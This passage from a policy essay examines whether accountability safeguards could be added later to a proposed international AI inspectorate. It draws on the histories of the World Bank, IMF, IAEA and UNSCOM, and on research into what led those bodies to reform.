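A defender of the blueprints could accept all this and still propose starting with a simple agency and adding safeguards once it is working. International organisations have sometimes added safeguards late, most often after a scandal.

The best evidence comes from *Making Global Governance Accountable*, a study by the Oxford political scientist Lall of 52 international institutions between 1960 and 2018. Lall scored each institution every year on five kinds of accountability mechanism: public access to information, performance evaluation, redress for outsiders, investigation of staff misconduct, and participation by outside groups. All five became more common, but the differences between institutions also grew. Policies on access to information, complaints by outsiders and staff misconduct spread mainly from the mid-1990s.

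The World Bank caused a scandal by supporting a dam project on India's Narmada River that did serious social and environmental damage. Campaigners had been demanding accountability from development banks since 1983. Well-connected groups in Washington persuaded the United States, Japan and Western European governments to threaten cuts in the Bank's funding. The Bank then created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after more than 45 years of lending and despite stiff opposition from senior managers. The Panel allowed people harmed by a Bank project to complain to someone other than the staff who ran it.

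The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank's sister institution, set up an independent evaluation office in 2001 but still had no complaints procedure for outsiders at the end of the period Lall studied. The WTO had neither. Two UN development agencies went through severe crises around the time of the Narmada campaign without making meaningful reforms.

Lall attributes much of the difference to the number of international campaign groups working in an institution's field. An increase of about 50 percent in their number was associated with a rise of 0.33 points in the institution's combined score, which is large by the standards of the data. Groups based in the five most powerful member states accounted for about half of the relationship. Such data cannot fully exclude other explanations, but the result held under several methods designed to rule out the possibility that reforms attracted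 the groups.

Lall also found that pressure from campaign groups had a strong effect on institutions that lend money or run field operations, and a much weaker one on institutions that monitor compliance. Lall attributes the weaker effect to the fact that governments can easily watch a monitor, which often relies on their own reports, and so gain less from formal oversight. An AI inspectorate would be harder to watch because it would examine secret code and suspected sites. Lall acknowledges that some security agreements also have monitoring too complex for states to oversee easily.

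Most members of MIRI's coalition would therefore have good reason to want outside oversight. The United States and China would have much less reason, because they could already see and veto what the body did, but only they could add the safeguards.

Lall also found that the relationship was markedly weaker when the count covered only groups in the largest one, two or three member economies than when it covered four or more. A council of two governments would give campaigners few places to apply pressure, and independent groups have little room to campaign in China. However, pressure on powerful states had more effect in institutions that gave those states more votes, so an American campaign could still matter a great deal.

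Groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI are unlikely to run such a campaign for a laboratory that has lost its chips, because they mostly want stricter limits on AI. AI companies have the money and the motive to demand an appeals procedure, but they might also use it to weaken the limits.

New oversight can also be weak by design. Many international organisations set up internal oversight offices, but scandals such as the one over the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies, revealed that these offices depended too much on the administrators they were supposed to oversee. *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* (2008) traces this partly to a poor domestic model, but also finds that states and officials deliberately weakened the offices further. MIRI's drafts would repeat the mistake by letting the Director-General disband the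 Legal and Compliance division.

A new AI agency might copy better practice from its partners, but drafters shouldn't count on it because the evidence is mixed. E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations* summarises research which found that formal links spread oversight mechanisms between organisations. But Lall tested whether institutions followed others with which they had formal ties and found no strong influence.

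Negotiators may not get a second chance either. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the next decade. They think such agreements need a rare moment when rivals feel highly vulnerable to each other but still have some mutual trust. If a crisis produces an AI treaty, the willingness to bargain may disappear soon after the signing.

The UN's Ombudsperson and the World Bank's Inspection Panel show that international bodies can be reformed after they are set up, but both reforms needed pressure from institutions those bodies did not control. European courts could refuse to apply the UN's sanctions list, and national governments could cut the World Bank's funding. Most members of MIRI's November coalition would have no comparable way to press for reform, since they would not fund the technical body.

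### Where the comparison fails

None of these bodies governed a technology as general as AI. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026), but it tracks materials with a few well-understood uses. An AI inspectorate would enter hospitals, banks and universities, where it would see much more confidential information unrelated to its purpose and therefore have many more opportunities for abuse.

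The inspectors would also need different skills. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that someone checking nuclear material need not be as capable as the people who produced it, but someone checking an AI system's capabilities must be. The IAEA is therefore a reasonable guide to counting chips, which is closer to nuclear inspection, but not to testing models. Most people who can test models work for the leading companies or for the American and Chinese governments, which would push the agency towards borrowing experts, the arrangement that failed UNSCOM.

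The record is weakest on defenders' main concern, that a right of appeal would let a dangerous violator escape. No check did so in these cases, but Bustani's case was about a job and Kadi's was about money, and neither involved a weapon that someone could finish building during the proceedings. UNSCOM had no independent appeals procedure to test. The cases support keeping an order in force during a review, but not letting a suspect continue the activity under review.

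Old institutions may also be poor guides to what states will accept now. *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on decades-old bodies may underestimate how much global governance has changed. States increasingly extend existing rules or make nonbinding arrangements, and are less inclined to found new organisations. This trend makes any strong AI agency less likely, with or without safeguards.

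The most important difference is that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot enforce anything by itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes these limits, and an AI agency built on the same model would share them. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the agency is valuable because it produces evidence credible enough for others to act on, as it did when it exposed North Korea's violations. Such an inspectorate has a strong interest in being honest, because it would have little influence if governments stopped believing its reports.

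Like the IAEA, MIRI's proposed technical body would leave the use of force to states. But because it would have power over training runs, and perhaps over the chips themselves, it would need governments' trust much less than the IAEA does, and would lose less by abusing that trust.
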